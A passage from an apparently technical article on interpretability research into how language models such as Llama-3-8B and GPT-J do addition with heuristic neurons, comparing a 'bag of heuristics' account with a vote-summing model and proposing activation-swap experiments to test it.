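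Many of the heuristic neurons may use the sum instead of computing it. Nikankin and colleagues show four randomly chosen addition neurons, of which the two in layers 16 and 17 respond to the numbers being added and the two in layer 31 respond to the result. Four neurons are too few to establish a pattern, but in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) labelled a larger set of neurons in Llama-3-8B that help with arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems alike. For addition in symbols, 79% of the labels concern the result.

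The two accounts therefore overlap. A neuron that is active when the sum is even could count as a parity heuristic or as part of a dial with two marks. But the accounts differ on how the neurons work together. On the dial account, neurons with the same period form a coordinated group, whereas the rules in a bag of heuristics could be unrelated.

### Why changing one rule shows little

Suppose a network answers 8 + 6 with five rules, each of which adds one point, or vote, to every number that fits it. The strongest candidates include:

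| Candidate | Even | Ends in 4 | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | From 10 to 19 | From 12 to 16 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No other number gets more than three votes. Removing any one rule still leaves 14 with the most votes. Replacing one rule's value with its value from another sum takes at most one vote from 14 and gives at most one to another number, which can then tie with 14 but not beat it. A researcher who recorded only the winning answer could conclude that none of the five rules matters. However, removing both range rules leaves 14 tied with 4, 24, 34 and every other number that ends in 4.

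Some of this redundancy comes from the rules themselves. An even number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 always ends in 4, so the second rule adds votes without adding information.

Nikankin and colleagues give a similar reason why removing all the neurons with one rule lowered accuracy by only 29 points on average. Each prompt fits several unrelated rules, so the other rules still support the right answer. They add that some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their rule, which also limits the effect of removing them.

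Changing many neurons together has a much larger effect. Naganna and colleagues looked for problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not another, then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. When they chose the shared neurons from the 50 most important in each layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Copying the activations of random sets of neurons of the same size corrected almost none.

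But both runs had the same numbers and therefore the same correct answer. If the copied neurons together encoded the final answer, the swap would have corrected the mistake regardless of which rules the individual neurons implemented. The experiment is good evidence that the neurons work as a group, but it doesn't test the individual rules.

### Adding votes instead of splitting inputs

Piecewise models don't suit rules that act on the same input. In the five-rule example, separating even sums from odd ones wouldn't isolate the parity rule, because both groups would still depend on the rules for last digits and ranges.

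The same difficulty seems to arise in Llama. *Arithmetic in the Wild* identifies two parity neurons that push in opposite directions. Setting both to zero moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. The right answer depends on parity and other periods together, so parity alone doesn't fully explain the model's answers for any group of inputs.

A better high-level model would have one variable for each rule and add up their effects. Let rₖ(x) be what rule k detects in the input x, such as whether the sum is even, and let vₖ(y, rₖ(x)) be the votes that this gives to answer y. Then

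score(y) = Σ vₖ(y, rₖ(x)),

where the sum runs over all the rules, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. The model of entity binding in the previous section has a similar form, with three mechanisms instead of many rules.

One way to test such a model on arithmetic would be as follows. This is a proposal, not a published experiment.

1. Sort the neurons into groups by rule, using one set of prompts. The 28 neurons in layer 18 already form groups by period.
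2. Swap one group at a time and record the change in the logit of every plausible answer. Use these changes to estimate the votes.
3. On new prompts, swap several groups at once, taking each from its own source. Compare the new logits with the totals that the model predicts.
4. Repeat the test with random groups of the same sizes.

The most useful swaps would have a predicted answer that is correct for neither input. In the five-rule example, the base could be 8 + 6 = 14 and the source 20 + 13 = 33. If we copy the rules for parity, last digit and remainder from the source but keep the two range rules from the base, 13 gets all five votes, while 33 gets three and 14 gets two. A high-level model with only one variable for the sum makes no prediction here because it cannot represent a partly swapped sum.

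In a real network, the votes might not simply add up. Neurons in later layers take earlier neurons' outputs as input, so changing a rule in layer 18 could also change the rules in later layers. To measure this, the researcher could perform each swap twice, once with the later neurons held at their base values and once with them free to change. If the effect of joint swaps differed greatly from the sum of the separate swaps' effects, a collection of independent rules would be a poor summary, even if every neuron had the right label.

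The labels also need checking across formats. Naganna and colleagues found that only 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition had exactly the same types of rule in symbols, code and word problems. Across all four operations, the average was 30.6%. A vote-summing model fitted to symbols may therefore need different groups for word problems.

The high-level summary should also predict the network's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts answered correctly with 50 answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts matched more heuristic neurons on average, and the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was only slightly lower. But that total leaves out the neurons' contributions to other answers' logits, so a wrong answer can still have a higher logit even when the correct one gets a large contribution.

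GPT-J's mistakes would be a good test. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. They tested whether failures to carry explained the answers that were 10 too low and found no evidence that they did. Votes from many heuristics could produce the same errors if the heuristics for the last digit were strong and those for the range were weak. If so, a model fitted only to prompts GPT-J answers correctly should predict which additions it gets wrong, and whether its answers are too high or too low.
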